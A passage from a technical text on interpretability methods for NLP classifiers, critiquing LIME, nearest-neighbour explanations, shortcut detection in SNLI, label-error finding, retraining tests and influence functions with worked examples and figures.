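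These gains are large mainly because LIME scores so low. On CoLA it scored 0.255, stable to within 0.002 over 30 random seeds, which means it ranked the unmarked word higher about three times out of four. A method without any signal would score about 0.5, so LIME's weights contained plenty of information but usually ranked the words in the wrong order. This conflicts with Mihaila and colleagues' explanation that deletion produces broken text that gives no signal about grammar.

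A likely cause is LIME's default, described earlier, of explaining class 1 regardless of the prediction. In the usual numbering, class 1 is "acceptable" in CoLA, "normal" in HateXplain and "positive" in SST-2. The CoLA test used only unacceptable sentences and the HateXplain test left out normal posts, so on both tasks every explanation would have been for a class the classifier had not predicted. The SST-2 test had equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, so half of its explanations would have been reversed and the average score would have been near 0.5, however good the weights were. LIME's scores on all three tasks fit this pattern.

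Mihaila and colleagues don't report which class they explained, so this is an inference. If it is right, LIME's corrected score on CoLA would be 1 − 0.255 = 0.745, because with two classes the weights for one are the negatives of the weights for the other. That is well above LIME-LLM's 0.598. They also give LIME's default kernel width as 0.75, but the documented default for text is 25. If they passed 0.75 to the text version, a ten-word sentence with one word missing would get a weight of about 10⁻¹⁰, and the surrogate would have almost nothing to fit. Until someone repeats the comparison with the predicted class and the documented width, the comparison isn't evidence that rewriting works better than deletion.

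LIME-LLM's score fell from 0.681 to 0.578 on SST-2 and from 0.627 to 0.550 on HateXplain when GPT-4.1 replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the writer. The classifier was the same, so the explanation depends considerably on which language model fills the gaps. In Mihaila and colleagues' figures, the combined similarity measure does best only on HateXplain, although they conclude that it improves the results consistently. Word overlap alone scored higher on CoLA (0.622), and embeddings alone scored higher on SST-2 (0.697). LLiMe failed to produce a valid explanation for 86% of the HateXplain texts, probably because safety filters stopped the language model from paraphrasing abuse.

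Even a flawless version of this comparison would measure only plausibility, because the annotators marked the words that justify the label to a person, and nobody checked whether BERT used them. A faithful explanation would therefore lose points if it highlighted a shortcut. The classifier had also labelled all 150 texts correctly, so the test left out the errors that people most need explained.

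LIME-LLM may also score well partly because Claude's choice of important words matches people's, whether or not BERT relied on those words. Claude can recognize, for example, that "terrible" is a reason to call a review negative. LIME-LLM tends to mask words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words, and its developers refined the prompts on texts with marked reasons, most of them supplied by a language model.

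## Reading neighbours and highlighted words together

Neighbours can suggest a pattern that the classifier may have learned, and LIME can check whether that pattern affects its output. Rajani and colleagues use the two explanations in this order to look for shortcuts. The procedure has five steps, though they don't carry out all of them in every case:

1. Choose an input that the classifier gets wrong and retrieve its nearest training examples.
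2. Look for a pattern that these neighbours share with one another and with the input.
3. Run LIME on the input for the wrongly predicted class, and check whether the words in the pattern have large weights.
4. Count how often the pattern occurs with each label in the training data.
5. Measure the classifier's accuracy on new inputs that contain the pattern.

Wrong predictions are the best ones to examine first, because a shortcut and a valid reason often lead to the same label. When a prediction is right, neighbours that share only a shortcut with the input can still seem to justify it.

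### Colour words and contradiction

The earlier pair about a man jumping into the air illustrates the first three steps. In the premise he wears a white shirt and an orange shirt, and the hypothesis is "A man's feet are not touching the ground". BERT, fine-tuned on 1,666 SNLI pairs, wrongly predicted contradiction. The four neighbours, all contradictions, were about a boxer in purple shorts, a woman in a purple dress and black boots, a woman in purple shorts with a black dog, and a young lady in purple and black running past an orange cone. Rajani and colleagues suspected that BERT had linked colour words to contradiction, and LIME did give high weights to colour words in the input. After further training data corrected the prediction, LIME no longer highlighted the colour words.

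The neighbours also fit other explanations, since all four pairs contain both "purple" and "black" and all four premises describe clothing. The input contains neither "purple" nor "black", so those words cannot have caused the error. Comparing the LIME weights of "orange" and "shirt" would help show whether colour or clothing led to it.

Rajani and colleagues didn't count the colour words or measure accuracy on inputs that contain them. A count would have been useful, because SNLI's design makes this shortcut unlikely. Each caption has one hypothesis of each kind, so a colour in the premise occurs about equally often with all three labels in the full corpus. A sample of 1,666 pairs can deviate only slightly from this. If 600 of them had a colour in the premise, contradiction's share of those would normally be within four percentage points of a third. BERT may instead have learned from pairs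 like the one about the boxer, where the colours, purple shorts in the premise and black pants in the hypothesis, are a valid reason for the label.

### "Not" after data augmentation

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton collected the additional training data for *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019) to make classifiers less sensitive to shortcuts. Their minimal edits flip the labels of existing examples, and for NLI one of the easiest ways to do that is to insert "not".

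This data corrected the prediction about the jumping man but introduced an error on another development pair, whose hypothesis is "One man is dressed up for a night out while the other is not" and whose correct label is neutral. BERT got this pair right when trained on the original pairs, and none of the four neighbours contained "not". After training on the augmented set, it predicted contradiction. All four neighbours now had "not" in the hypothesis, and three were labelled contradiction. The fourth was labelled entailment, evidently by mistake, since its hypothesis contradicts its premise that people are looking at things under microscopes.

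LIME gave "not" the highest weight. Rajani and colleagues then counted the word and report that it occurs about 37% of the time in the original training data and 60% in the augmented data. They don't break these figures down by label, which matters because a word that became equally more common with every label would not be a shortcut. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) makes this comparison and finds that negation is more closely tied to contradiction in the augmented data than in the original pairs.

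Finally, BERT's accuracy on entailment pairs that contain a negation fell by 10% with the augmented data. To attribute this drop to negation, we would also need to know whether accuracy fell less on entailment pairs without a negation and rose on contradictions with one, as it should if the model uses negation as a shortcut for predicting contradiction. Rajani and colleagues report neither, but *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* again supports them. On two other test sets, models trained on augmented data did worse on pairs that contain a negation but aren't contradictions.

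BERT cannot have learned simply that "not" means contradiction. The hypothesis about the jumping man also contains "not", and the augmented model correctly labelled it entailment. Its four neighbours for that input all had "not" or "isn't" in the hypothesis and were all entailments. A reader who saw only that list might conclude that BERT associates negation with entailment.

### Patterns that appear by chance

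It is easy to find a pattern in four texts. Suppose that a share q of the training pairs with a given label have some feature, such as a colour word or a person's age. Four random pairs with that label all have it with probability q⁴. A reader who would notice any of m such features, if these were independent, would find at least one shared by all four with probability

1 − (1 − q⁴)ᵐ

For q = 0.3, a particular feature appears in all four texts only 0.8% of the time, but the chance that at least one of 50 possible features does is 33%. For q = 0.5, that chance is 96%. Real neighbours are even more likely to share features, because the search picks texts that resemble one another in the embedding space, including in ways that don't affect the output.

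One safeguard is to write down the suspected pattern, then check it on texts that were not used to find it. If 30 of the next 50 neighbours mention a colour, compared with 20 of 50 random training pairs with the same label, the difference is about two standard errors, which is worth following up but not conclusive. Neighbours of other misclassified inputs provide a further check.

A program can also search for the pattern. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, trained a logistic regression on word counts to separate the training examples most similar to an input from the least similar ones. Words with large coefficients are possible shortcuts. They tried this on film reviews containing a numerical rating, which BERT used as a shortcut. With Euclidean similarity, a number from 1 to 10 was among the top five words for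 99 of 100 test reviews. Using integrated gradients to highlight words in the test reviews themselves found a number for 78. Comparing the neighbours with random examples of the same label would be a stricter test, since the least similar examples mostly belong to another class and differ in many irrelevant ways.

Counts can also mislead by chance. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, every pair containing "nobody is" or "nobody has" was a contradiction. But if a phrase occurs only three times, all three pairs will be contradictions by chance about once in 27 cases, and a corpus contains thousands of rare phrases. Reports should therefore give the number of occurrences along with the percentage.

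### Which steps are evidence

The neighbours' shared pattern is only a hypothesis. A LIME weight is evidence about only one input, and it doesn't show that the classifier learned to use the word from the neighbours. The count shows that a shortcut was available in the training data, but not that the classifier uses it. Low accuracy on inputs with the pattern shows a weakness, although those inputs may be harder for other reasons.

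Editing inputs gives more direct evidence. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts in image data, such as a hospital tag on X-rays of one class. To test whether a network relied on the tag, they added it to images from other classes and counted how many predictions switched to the tag's class. One could test the colour hypothesis in the same way by adding "orange" before "shirt" in premises that mention no colours. This almost never changes the correct label, so frequent switches to contradiction would be strong evidence for the hypothesis. Adding "not" changes the correct label, so testing for reliance on that word needs a rewrite that keeps the meaning, such as replacing "not outdoors" with "indoors".

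Pezeshkpour and colleagues also end their procedure by editing the text. In a classifier for abusive tweets, masking "you" flipped 13.6% of predictions on tweets containing it, while masking a random token flipped 1.8%. In the film reviews, deleting the rating flipped 9% of predictions, but inverting it, so that 1 became 9, flipped 34%. The rest of the review usually supported the same label, so deletion understated how much the rating could influence BERT. LIME also works by deletion, so a modest LIME weight doesn't rule out a shortcut.

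LIME-style highlights can also raise false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues found that highlighting methods sometimes indicated that networks relied on a planted signal when they did not. They also asked 200 people to judge image classifiers using explanations, including highlighted pixels and ranked training examples. None of the explanations helped people who had not been told which shortcut to look for. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations can reveal unsuspected shortcuts. Even so, testing a specific suspicion is much more reliable than looking through explanations in the hope of noticing a problem.

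### Finding wrong labels

Neighbours can also help find labelling errors, as with the mislabelled microscope pair. When the nearest training example's label differs from the classifier's prediction, that label may be wrong. Rajani and colleagues tested this by deliberately changing 10% of the labels in the 1,666-pair training set. They fine-tuned BERT on the altered set, ran it on the development set, and flagged a training pair whenever it was an input's nearest neighbour and its label differed from BERT's prediction.

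Averaged over three random seeds, the precision was 0.84 and the recall 0.73. The method therefore flagged roughly 145 pairs and found about 122 of the approximately 167 wrong labels. Finding as many errors by the usual alternative, inspecting the training examples with the highest loss, would require going through about 65% of the training set. That is hardly better than checking pairs at random, since a random 65% of the pairs would contain about 65% of the errors. BERT had probably memorised many of the wrong labels by then, which would have made their loss low.

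Real errors are likely to be harder to find than randomly changed labels, because annotators tend to make mistakes on ambiguous pairs. When Rajani and colleagues applied the method to the augmented data, it flagged both mislabelled and correctly labelled pairs. In one correctly labelled contradiction, the premise has a BMX rider with no gloves and the hypothesis says the rider has gloves.

The method also checks only training pairs that are the nearest neighbour of some development input. SNLI's 9,842 development inputs are plenty for 1,666 training pairs but could cover at most 1.8% of the full training set. On a large training set, it makes more sense to use the training examples themselves as queries, excluding each from its own results. A person should then check the flagged labels.

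### Words that drive the prediction and words that make two texts similar

An explanation that shows a neighbour beside the input can also highlight the words that connect them, measured by how much each word changes the distance between the two. These words may differ from the ones LIME highlights, which are measured by how much they change the class probability.

To compute similarity highlights, keep the neighbour's embedding fixed, delete each word of the input in turn, and run the shortened text through the same classifier. If h is the input's embedding, h₋ the embedding without the word and h′ the neighbour's, the word's score is

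‖h₋ − h′‖² − ‖h − h′‖²

A positive score means the word brings the two texts closer. To score the neighbour's words, one keeps the input fixed and deletes words from the neighbour. LIME can also score words this way, deleting many at once, if one replaces the class probability with the similarity to the neighbour.

The two kinds of highlight can disagree because they measure different effects of deleting a word. Let δ = h − h₋ be the shift that the word causes. With a linear head, deleting the word lowers the difference between the scores of classes j and k by (wⱼ − wₖ)·δ and raises the squared distance to the neighbour by ‖δ‖² − 2δ·(h − h′). The change in scores depends only on the part of δ along the few directions that the head uses, while the change in distance depends on all of δ and on where the neighbour lies.

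For example, suppose that a classifier has two classes, contradiction and everything else, and that the first coordinate of a two-dimensional embedding is the difference between their scores. The neighbour is at (1, 1):

| Text | Embedding | Probability of contradiction | Squared distance to the neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full input | (2, 0) | 0.88 | 2 |
| Without "not" | (0, 0) | 0.50 | 2 |
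| Without "purple" | (2, −2) | 0.88 | 10 |
| Without "today" | (1, 1) | 0.73 | 0 |

"Not" strongly affects the prediction but has a similarity score of zero. "Purple" has no effect on the prediction, yet it is the main reason the two texts are close. "Today" has a negative similarity score because it separates them. If a display coloured "purple" in both texts without explanation, most readers would assume it caused the prediction, so the caption has to state what the colours measure.

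Negation can produce this kind of disagreement in real embeddings. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about university funding that differ only in the words "very well". Their embeddings from SONAR, a general-purpose model, have a cosine of 0.96. Negating one of the sentences raises the cosine to 0.98. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies that found the same weakness in other similarity models. A classifier fine-tuned for NLI may represent "not" more strongly, but the word can still contribute little to a distance over 768 dimensions.

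Deleting words may also be a poor way to explain similarity. Lozano, Dementieva and Fraser (2026), in *Explainable Semantic Textual Similarity via Dissimilar Span Detection*, ran LIME on the similarity score to find the phrases in which two sentences differ in meaning. On pairs with such a difference, LIME had an F1 score of 0.223, compared with 0.542 for marking every word that the other sentence lacks. With the same embedding model as LIME, swapping phrases from one sentence into the other and recording the gain in similarity scored 0.423 and took 11 minutes, compared with 1,982 for LIME. These scores measure agreement with human annotations, so a low score may partly reflect an embedding model that ignores the difference.

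Opitz and colleagues have a more basic objection to single-word scores. Similarity depends on how two texts match, so a word in one text matters only in combination with the other. They recommend methods that score pairs of words, but the methods they describe need two backward passes per embedding dimension, or 1,536 for a 768-dimensional model. A cheaper approximation uses deletions. If δₐ is the shift from deleting word a in the input, and δ_b the shift from deleting word b in the neighbour, then

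2 δₐ·δ_b

is the part of their effect on the squared distance that neither deletion produces alone. It is large and positive when both words push their texts in the same direction. Two texts with 17 and 12 words need only 31 runs of the classifier for all 204 pairs, because each shortened text needs only one embedding.

The length of the shift can't replace either kind of highlight. In the table, removing "not" and removing "purple" both shift the embedding by 2, but only one of them affects the prediction. *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) measures this length after replacing a token with the most similar one in the vocabulary.

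### Scoring words by the neighbours' labels

Wallace and colleagues score a word using both the model's predictions and the similarity between examples. They delete the word, retrieve neighbours again, and measure the drop in conformity, which is the share of neighbours whose labels match the original prediction. They compute conformity over 75 neighbours at each of several layers, and label each neighbour with the model's own prediction for it.

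The tests used LSTM and convolutional networks, not transformers. On film reviews averaging 20 words, conformity highlighted 3.65 words per text, while the drop in the classifier's confidence highlighted 5.79. Conformity also handled context better. When "terribly" was inserted before praise such as "impressive" in 66 positive reviews, confidence gave it an average rank of 1.68, counting from the most negative word, and conformity gave it 7.9.

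On SNLI, conformity gave higher ranks than confidence to words already known to be associated with a label. "Sleeping" had an average rank of 1.64 in contradictions, against 2.34 with confidence, and "no" had 2.53 against 5.74. Wallace and colleagues take this as a sign that conformity is better at finding shortcuts. But nobody had established how much the network relied on each word, so a method that exaggerated the role of these words would also have ranked them highly.

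Conformity also misses some important words. If a review praises a film in four different ways, deleting one leaves almost all the neighbours positive, so every word gets a score near zero. A high score also doesn't mean that a reader will understand the neighbours. Wallace and colleagues found no neighbours that people could interpret for SNLI or the film reviews, unlike Rajani and colleagues, who used BERT.

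The insensitivity comes partly from counting votes, because each neighbour counts equally, even if it was barely close enough to be included. *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2025) replaces the vote between two classes with a margin. For a single nearest neighbour, this is the squared distance to the nearest example of the other class minus the squared distance to the nearest example of the predicted class. For k neighbours, the margin instead uses the example in each class that ranks (k + 1)/2 by closeness. The margin is positive exactly when the predicted class wins the vote.

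If deleting a word changes these distances from 415 and 400 to 406 and 405, the vote stays the same but the margin falls from 15 to 1. Bley and colleagues trace the margin back to the input features, which takes about as much computation as two predictions. Their explanations of nearest-neighbour classifiers beat SHAP and single-feature removal on 9 of 11 datasets. The datasets were tables and images, and the classifiers measured distances between raw features. With a transformer's embeddings, the method would score the embedding dimensions, and one would still have to trace those scores back to words.

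A shortcut for estimating a word's importance without deleting words is to measure how close its final-layer vector is to the CLS vector. In *PFLex* (2025), Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva found that words with high LIME weights tend to lie near the CLS vector in BERT's last layer, but that distance alone is not a good enough measure of importance. They therefore trained a small network on LIME's weights to predict a word's importance from the two vectors. Its scores had a cosine similarity with LIME's of about 0.6 over all words and more than 0.9 for the top tenth. Scoring a 30-word text took 0.55 seconds, compared with 41 seconds for LIME.

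Removing the top-ranked word reduced an emotion classifier's accuracy from 93% to 34% with PFLex and to 20% with LIME, so PFLex, the faster method, was somewhat worse at finding the decisive word. PFLex also learns any systematic errors in LIME's weights, so agreement between the two isn't independent confirmation. In addition, a word's final-layer vector represents more than that word.

### Highlighting inside the retrieved examples

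Highlighting words in the input cannot reveal some shortcuts, such as the word-overlap shortcut described earlier. Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested this shortcut on pairs where every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. Highlights on such a pair cannot single out the overlapping words, because the hypothesis has no other words to compare them with. The training examples do contain other words, so they computed the gradient of the similarity with respect to each token of the retrieved example, which gives similarity highlights without deleting any tokens. With Euclidean similarity, the top token occurred in both premise and hypothesis 71.6% of the time, compared with 16.7% for a random token.

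They also planted shortcuts in film reviews and asked nine graduate students to find them. The students identified 3.7% of the planted words from influential training examples alone, 31.6% from highlights on the input, and 47.0% from highlights inside the training examples. When the examples had no highlights, the students mostly gave up early. The study was small. It also selected examples using an approximation to influence functions, so the percentages may differ for nearest neighbours.

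In *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (2023), Kenny, Delaney and Keane link an input image to a training image by matching a region in each. They take the input region that matters most to the prediction and search the 50 nearest neighbours for the most similar region. The matching region must also be important to the network's classification of the neighbour, which excludes regions that merely look alike. To check the regions, they covered them in the training images and trained the network further. Accuracy fell more than when they covered random regions.

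The benefit to users was small. Kenny and colleagues showed 163 people images that a network had misclassified, each paired with a neighbour, with or without marked regions. The marks made a difference mainly for ambiguous images, such as a pot pie decorated with lemons that the network had labelled "lemon". In one of two sets of images, people rated such labels 3.04 out of 5 for correctness with the marks and 2.83 without. The researchers separated the ambiguous images only after seeing the ratings, so this result is tentative.

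For text, one can apply the same requirement by running LIME on each neighbour as well as on the input. Two words are then linked only if both have high weights for the predicted class. With four neighbours and LIME's default settings, this takes 20,000 additional classifier calls. For the man dressed up for a night out, this method would link "not" in the input to "not" in a neighbour only if the word also raised the probability of contradiction in the neighbour.

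## Testing whether the retrieved examples shaped the decision

A training example can be close to the input without having shaped the decision. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* labels its own retrieved examples "Similarity not causation".

The training examples nearest to an input can each affect its score much less than a distant one does. Suppose a very small model predicts a score θx from a single number x, and training chooses the θ with the smallest squared error. Ten training examples have x = 1 and a true score of 1, and an eleventh has x = 10 and a true score of 0. The fitted θ is 10/110, so an input with x = 1 gets a score of 0.091. Removing one of the ten examples identical to this input only lowers its score to 0.083, while removing the eleventh, which is the farthest away, raises it to 1.

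The ten close examples are redundant, since training on nine of them would have nearly the same effect on the decision as training on all ten. The distant one matters because no other example resembles it and the model fits it badly, neither of which can be inferred from its distance to the input.

### Removing examples and retraining

The direct test is to remove the retrieved examples, retrain the classifier from the same starting point, and see what changes. A comparison run should remove the same number of random examples, because any smaller training set may give a worse model. Both versions need several random seeds, since the seed sets the head's initial weights and the order of the training texts, which also affect predictions. The model randomization test can't replace this test because it only checks whether a ranking depends on the trained weights.

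If a classifier decides by a vote among neighbours, one can delete an example from the index and recount the vote, but an ordinary classifier needs a complete training run for every removal. *LoRIF* (2026) used 2,550 runs to check 50 training examples, because each of 50 seeds required one run with all the data and 50 runs with one example missing. All the runs for a seed used the same initial weights and the same batches, so removing an example left one batch with seven texts instead of eight. Without fixed batches, one missing text would shift every later batch and add noise to the comparison.

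The effect of removing a single training example is usually smaller than the noise between training runs. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) found correlations below 0.05 between the effects of single removals in runs that differed only in their initial weights. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) describes the usual remedy of averaging each removal's effect over many seeds, but warns that this average can still be hard to obtain.

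Larger removals give a clearer signal. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, retrained models on many random subsets of the training data. They then compared how much an input's output varied with the seed and with the choice of subset. The ratio of these two variances, λ, was 0.19 for BERT on a question-answering task and 3.43 for a small image network on CIFAR-10. Noise of this kind makes any attribution method look worse than it is. If a method's predictions have a true correlation ρ with the outputs of retrained models, then with R seeds per subset the measured correlation is about

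ρ / √(1 + λ/R)

With one seed, this is 92% of the true value for BERT but only 47% for the image network. Two seeds per subset are enough to estimate λ and correct for it. This correction let Vary and colleagues match the accuracy of the usual five-seed evaluation with two to five times fewer training runs.

A rough calculation shows why the same approach fails for single examples. Suppose the training set has 10,000 texts, each subset contains half of them, and the effects of different texts simply add up. The variance from removing one text is then about 1/2,500 of the variance between subsets, so λ rises from 0.19 to 475. It would take about 475 seeds to reduce the noise in the average to the size of a typical effect.

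### What often-retrieved examples contribute

Rajani and colleagues removed examples in groups. They used BERT and the 1,666 original SNLI pairs, retrieved 16 neighbours for every training pair, and counted how often each pair appeared among the neighbours. They then removed the pairs that appeared most often, retrained from scratch, and averaged the results over three seeds.

Removing the 10% of pairs retrieved most often, about 167 pairs, lowered accuracy by 4.6%, compared with 1.2% for random pairs. Raising the share to 30% lowered accuracy by "another 6%", compared with 4% for random pairs. If both of these are additional losses, the totals are 10.6% and 5.2%. Removing the first 10% would then have reduced accuracy nearly four times as much as removing random pairs, and removing the next 20% only 1.5 times as much.

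This is reasonable evidence that the pairs retrieved most often matter to the model as a whole. It would be stronger if Rajani and colleagues had reported how much the results varied across the three seeds and which labels the removed pairs had. If most of the 167 pairs were contradictions, removing them would have unbalanced the classes, which random removal hardly does. Removing random pairs with the same mix of labels would have been a better control.

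Rajani and colleagues go further and conclude that the prediction for a specific test example is highly correlated with its neighbours. But they removed the same pairs for every input, whether or not those pairs were its neighbours. The sleeping man example could have kept all its neighbours in the training set, and accuracy could have fallen mainly on inputs that also kept theirs. The retrained models could have helped to settle this without further training, because if neighbours matter to individual predictions, accuracy should fall most on the inputs that lost the most neighbours.

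### Testing a single prediction

To test one prediction, someone has to remove that input's own neighbours and then look at that input. Pezeshkpour and colleagues did this for 50 sentiment texts and 50 NLI pairs. For each input they removed the 50 or 500 highest-ranked training examples, retrained BERT, and measured the change in the probability of the class it had originally predicted. The training sets had 6,920 sentiment texts and 10,000 NLI pairs. The average changes were:

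| Examples removed | Sentiment, 50 | Sentiment, 500 | NLI, 50 | NLI, 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.028 | −0.021 | −0.039 | −0.029 |
| Nearest by Euclidean distance | −0.028 | −0.540 | −0.102 | −0.266 |
| Nearest by cosine | −0.072 | −0.430 | −0.088 | −0.306 |
| Highest dot product | −0.059 | −0.513 | −0.106 | −0.273 |
| Influence functions | −0.054 | −0.526 | −0.042 | −0.407 |
| Gradient dot product | −0.058 | −0.516 | −0.022 | −0.446 |

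Removing the 500 nearest examples had a large effect in both tasks, while removing 50 had little or no effect on sentiment. An explanation usually shows about four neighbours, and removing only those would probably have no measurable effect.

Removing random examples also lowered the probability, but removing 500 lowered it no more than removing 50, so the drop seems to come from retraining itself. The first model favoured the original class partly by luck, and a second training run will therefore lower that class's probability more often than raise it. A drop after removing the retrieved examples is meaningful only when compared with the drop after random removal.

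Euclidean distance and cosine retrieved largely the same examples, yet their results in the table differ by 0.044 when 50 sentiment texts are removed and by 0.110 when 500 are. These gaps give an idea of the noise, so smaller differences between other methods do not show that one is better.

Even the large drops may have little to do with the particular input, because the model may just have lost many typical examples of the class. Most of the 500 nearest sentiment texts probably have the predicted label, and 500 texts are about a seventh of a class if the classes are equally large. The dot product also tends to return the same texts, those with long vectors, for many inputs, yet removing its top 500 caused almost as large a drop as removing the nearest 500 by Euclidean distance. Pezeshkpour and colleagues compared the results only with fully random removal, which cannot rule out this explanation.

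A stricter test for the sleeping man would need four sets of training runs, all with the same ten seeds:

1. Train on all the data.
2. Train without the 50 nearest neighbours of the sleeping-man pair.
3. Train without 50 random pairs that have the same labels as those neighbours.
4. Train without the 50 nearest neighbours of an unrelated input that the model also labels contradiction.

Suppose that removing the pair's own neighbours lowers the probability of contradiction by 0.15 on average, while each of the other two removals lowers it by 0.03, with standard errors of about 0.02. That would be good evidence that the neighbours, as a group, supported this prediction. If removing the unrelated input's neighbours lowered the probability just as much, the model would seem to have learned about contradictions in general from the removed pairs. If none of the removals had an effect, the neighbours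 might still matter but be redundant, and the test would be worth repeating with 500 neighbours. None of these outcomes would show that any one of the four displayed pairs was responsible.

Forty training runs for one prediction are too many for routine use but feasible for a sample of inputs. Keeping the embeddings fixed and retraining only the head takes much less computation. With a small penalty on large weights, a linear head has a single best solution, so the seed makes no difference and training takes seconds. This shortcut misses any effect the removed examples had on the embeddings, which may be most of their effect.

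### Estimating the effect without retraining

Influence functions estimate the effect of a removal from the finished model. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted them from an older statistical technique. As before, let g be the gradient of the loss for the input and gᵢ the gradient for training example i. Let n be the number of training examples and H the Hessian, which is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Removing example i changes the loss on the input by approximately

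(1/n) · gᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

The gradient gᵢ describes how example i was influencing the weights. Multiplying it by H⁻¹ gives the change in the weights when that influence is removed, which is larger in directions that the other examples constrain only weakly. Multiplying this change by g gives the resulting change in the loss on the input. If the loss is for the predicted class, a positive result means that the example supported the prediction.

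Koh and Liang derive the formula by treating removal as a very small reduction in an example's weight, so it works best when the effect is small. In the eleven-example model, it correctly predicts that removing one of the close examples lowers the score by 0.008. For the distant example, it predicts a rise of 0.083, but the true rise is 0.909. The formula gets the direction and the ranking right but underestimates the rise by a factor of eleven.

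For a two-class linear head on fixed embeddings, the formula also shows where similarity comes in. Apart from the factor 1/n, the size of the estimate is

(1 − p)(1 − pᵢ) · |hᵀ H⁻¹ hᵢ|

Here p is the probability the model gives to the input's predicted class, and pᵢ is the probability it gives to the human label of training example i. When pᵢ is 0.99, the factor (1 − pᵢ) is 0.01, compared with 0.80 when pᵢ is 0.20. Close neighbours with the predicted label are often examples the model already fits well, so their estimated influence tends to be small.

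The embeddings appear only in the last factor, where H⁻¹ changes how their similarity is measured. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and found that some training images of 7s made the model less confident about a test image of a 7. A plain dot product of the images would have counted all of those training images as helpful.

According to Pezeshkpour and colleagues, storing H for all of BERT would take about 12 petabytes. Programs therefore estimate the product H⁻¹g by repeated sampling, often for only the upper layers or the head. Simpler methods omit H and use the gradient dot product gᵀgᵢ or the gradient cosine.

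Influence estimates can also suggest which examples to remove in a retraining test. In *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023) looked for the smallest set of training texts whose removal would reverse a prediction. They added up estimated influences until the total was enough to change the class, tried to shrink the set, and retrained without it. Their classifiers were logistic regressions, some using BERT embeddings. With these embeddings, they found a set for 79% of film reviews but 9% of student essays. When they found one, retraining reversed the prediction in 76% to 91% of cases, depending on the task.

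The sets were mostly too large to display, averaging 303 texts for film reviews, but there were exceptions. In one case, a classifier wrongly labelled as negative a review praising a film that rises above its "sex drugs and show tunes plot". Removing a single training text corrected the error. That text was a negative review which called a film "an overstylized pureed melange of sex psychology drugs and philosophy". Yang and colleagues regard the resemblance as superficial, but the training text still influenced the decision.

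### How far influence and similarity agree

Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, first tested whether influence estimates work for BERT. Even with only 10,000 training examples per task and only the last four layers fine-tuned, computing the estimates for one input took about ten minutes. For each input, they removed the 10% of training examples with the highest positive influence and retrained the model with five seeds. The model's confidence in its prediction fell by 6.0% on sentiment analysis, compared with 1.7% after random removal. On NLI it fell by 11.6%, while random removal raised it by 0.1%. Removing the examples with the most negative influence raised confidence slightly in both tasks.

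The estimates are in the expected direction, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Han and colleagues removed 1,000 of 10,000 sentiment texts and saw a 6% drop. Pezeshkpour and colleagues removed 500 of 6,920 texts from the same dataset and saw a drop of 0.526 in probability. Han and colleagues froze eight of BERT's twelve layers, which may have limited how much removing texts could change the model, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

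The most influential examples often look nothing like the input. Han and colleagues tested the premise "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" with the hypothesis "The secretary encouraged the manager". The example that most supported the model's answer, entailment, had "Because you're having fun" as both premise and hypothesis. Another paired "Inverse price caps" with "Inward caps on price". In these examples, as in the input, the premise and hypothesis share many words, which fits the word-overlap shortcut.

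Han and colleagues compared influential training examples with words highlighted by gradient scores. On sentiment, training texts that contained the input's most highlighted word tended to have more influence on the prediction, but on NLI they tended to have less. In NLI, influential examples may therefore fail to confirm that a highlighted word mattered, even when both methods work as intended.

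Pezeshkpour and colleagues ranked 500 training examples for each of 100 inputs and found only a modest correlation between rankings by embedding similarity and rankings by gradients. In the self-retrieval check described earlier, plain influence functions ranked a sentiment training text first for itself only 0.01% of the time, compared with 95.9% for gradient cosine. The low rate is not necessarily an error, because a well-fitted text may have little influence on its own prediction. But influence functions also chose the same examples with long gradients for any input, which is the hub problem again.

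In the newest comparison, Schoenegger and Roth tested twelve methods on seven language models with up to 8 billion weights, using 1,000 documents from each of five datasets. The correlation between gradient and embedding rankings was negligible, well below what Pezeshkpour and colleagues had found for BERT. This pattern was broadly the same for all seven models. However, Schoenegger and Roth studied text generation and note that the results may differ for classifiers.

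They also tried a more lenient test, which uses one method's scores to predict which of two training documents another method ranks higher. Methods that used the same kind of information usually agreed on more than 75% of pairs. Among methods that used different kinds, only word overlap and general-purpose embeddings agreed on more than 65%. These figures may overstate the agreement, because the test fits a separate weight for each input and the weight can be negative. Two methods with exactly opposite rankings would therefore count as agreeing perfectly.

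*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) used essentially the identical class test, which measures plausibility. It checked how often each method retrieved training examples of the same class as the input. Similarity between the model's internal representations did better than influence functions on all three datasets.

*Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) found that in large language models, gradient similarity depends mainly on the format of the answer rather than the content of the task. Two unrelated questions can therefore seem to influence each other because both have one-word answers. In a classifier, every answer is a class label, so the format cannot vary, but the label itself affects the gradient in a similar way. The gradient ranking can therefore disagree with the embedding ranking even if the embeddings accurately show which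 texts the model treats alike.

### How reliable the influence estimates are

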